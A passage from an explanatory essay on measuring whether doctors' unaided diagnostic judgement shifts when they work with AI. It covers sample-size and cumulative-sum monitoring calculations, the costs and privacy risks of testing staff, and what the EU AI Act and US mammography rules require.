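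where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.25, this gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 decisions in each period. Detecting a rise to only 22% would take about 6,500.

The formula assumes that all the decisions are independent, but several answers from one doctor count for less than the same number from different doctors, as with the medical students' answers. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in decisions that comes from lasting differences between doctors, measures how much this matters. If it is ρ and each doctor judges m cases, the hospital must multiply the number of decisions by

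1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each doctor judges 50 cases and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The hospital then needs about 3,800 decisions in each period, or about 76 doctors. Asking each doctor to judge more cases barely reduces the number of doctors needed. With 200 cases each, the hospital would still need about 60 doctors, and no number of cases per doctor would bring that figure below 55.

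These figures assume that the hospital samples different doctors and cases in each period. If the same doctors judge the same cases twice, each answer can be compared with the earlier one, and lasting differences between doctors and between cases cancel out. The estimated shift then depends only on the answers that change. If 10% of answers switch to the bare diagnosis and 5% switch away from it, the net rise is again 5 points, but the hospital would need only about 470 pairs of answers to detect it.

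Ten doctors with 50 cases each could supply these pairs if the AI affected every doctor equally. It probably won't. If the changes cluster within doctors as much as before, the hospital would need about 33 doctors, still less than half of 76. This reduction depends on doctors being fairly consistent. If their second answers were unrelated to their first, the hospital would again need about 1,100.

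Finding out whether the AI caused the rise takes more people, because the hospital has to compare the change among AI users with the change in a group without AI. Both changes are uncertain, so each group must be about twice as large and the whole study about four times as large, which is about 130 doctors for the repeated-cases design. Few departments have that many, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

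### Catching a slow change

A study with only two test dates may not find a shift until years after it began. For routine monitoring, a hospital can use a cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations until the total passes a set limit.

Suppose the hospital checks 400 notes on uncertain cases each month, and 20% normally contain the bare diagnosis. Chance alone gives the monthly share a standard error of 2 percentage points. The hospital subtracts 21 from each month's percentage, which allows for small fluctuations, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It investigates when the total passes 10.

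| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnoses (%) | 21 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

No single month here looks alarming. A simpler rule that raised an alarm when one month exceeded 26%, three standard errors over the norm, would take an average of 44 months to detect a lasting rise to 22%, while the cumulative chart would take about 10. Under ideal conditions, either method would raise a false alarm less than once in 60 years. If the share instead rose by a quarter of a point each month, the cumulative chart would pass its limit after about a year, when the share had reached 23%.

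The 20% baseline has to stay fixed. If a hospital reset it each January to the previous year's average, each year's drift would become part of the new baseline.

The chart doesn't show what caused a change. A bad flu season might make bare diagnoses more common because more patients obviously have pneumonia. Staff and patients also change, so real notes vary more than the calculation assumes and false alarms will be more frequent. The chart is therefore most useful as a low-effort first warning. When it passes its limit, the hospital can repeat the archived cases to find out whether doctors' unaided judgement has changed.

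### The costs of watching

People usually take more care when they know they are being tested, so an announced unaided session measures what a doctor can do rather than the norm, which is what she does on a busy Friday afternoon. Comparisons between sessions can still be fair if she tries equally hard each time. Mixing archived cases into her normal work would give a more realistic picture, but it would take time away from patients, and someone might act on a fictitious record. Staff should at least agree to the method in advance, even if they don't know which cases are tests.

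Taking away a useful AI can harm the people it helps. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a clinic that screened 500 women without AI to monitor its staff would expect to find 0.7 fewer cancers. Testing staff on archived cases avoids this harm, and so does asking doctors for their own answer first, as long as they see the AI's answer before anyone acts.

Monitoring can also become surveillance. Greengrass argues that clinicians will hide their doubts if they expect a manager to read them, which would ruin both the data and the clinicians' trust. His framework keeps individual records away from line managers, appraisals and disciplinary proceedings, and releases results only for groups large enough to hide each person's identity. He acknowledges that institutions may not keep to this, since they often find new uses for data they already hold. Participation would be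 voluntary, so the doctors who take part may be those who were already careful.

There is also a statistical reason for restraint, because tests that could reliably measure a hospital's doctors as a group would be nearly useless for judging any one of them. One doctor's share of bare diagnoses could easily rise from 20% to 30% by chance between two different sets of 50 cases. The drawback of this protection is that the hospital might have evidence that a particular doctor had become unsafe and be unable to use it. Greengrass leaves such cases to existing systems for handling concerns about competence.

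### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but does not require anyone to measure it. Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) covers high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in criminal proceedings and education, and some regulated products such as medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

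Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat this as a duty to include a warning. They argue that the law should be read to require measures that work, because the same article requires oversight to be effective. The experiments with biased autocomplete, where warnings made no difference, support their concern. They also note that providers control the system's design, while employers control users' workload and training, which also affect automation bias.

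Enforcement would be difficult because a single decision rarely proves automation bias. A doctor who accepted a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records for signs such as approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the case. Those signs might reveal careless checking, but they would not appear if a doctor checked carefully using standards that had shifted.

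The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and report serious incidents. They must also tell workers before introducing such a system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. None of these duties involves tracking whether the staff's own judgement is changing. Logs kept for only six months would also cover too little time to compare one year with the next.

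These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee a particular level of it. Software that only drafts notes or letters may fall outside the high-risk rules, depending on its intended purpose.

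Technical standards could still require more. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which could lead providers to test how people behave with their systems. Those tests would still mainly cover errors made while the AI is in use.

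Older rules for mammography come closer to tracking human judgement. US regulations require clinics to follow up positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results, and review the figures for each radiologist at least once a year. The rules were not designed to detect the influence of AI, and they don't require a record of what the radiologist would have concluded without it. It is unclear whether any regulator or professional body requires that record. Adding it to the mammography review would mean asking radiologists to note their own reading before they see the AI's, at least for a sample of patients.
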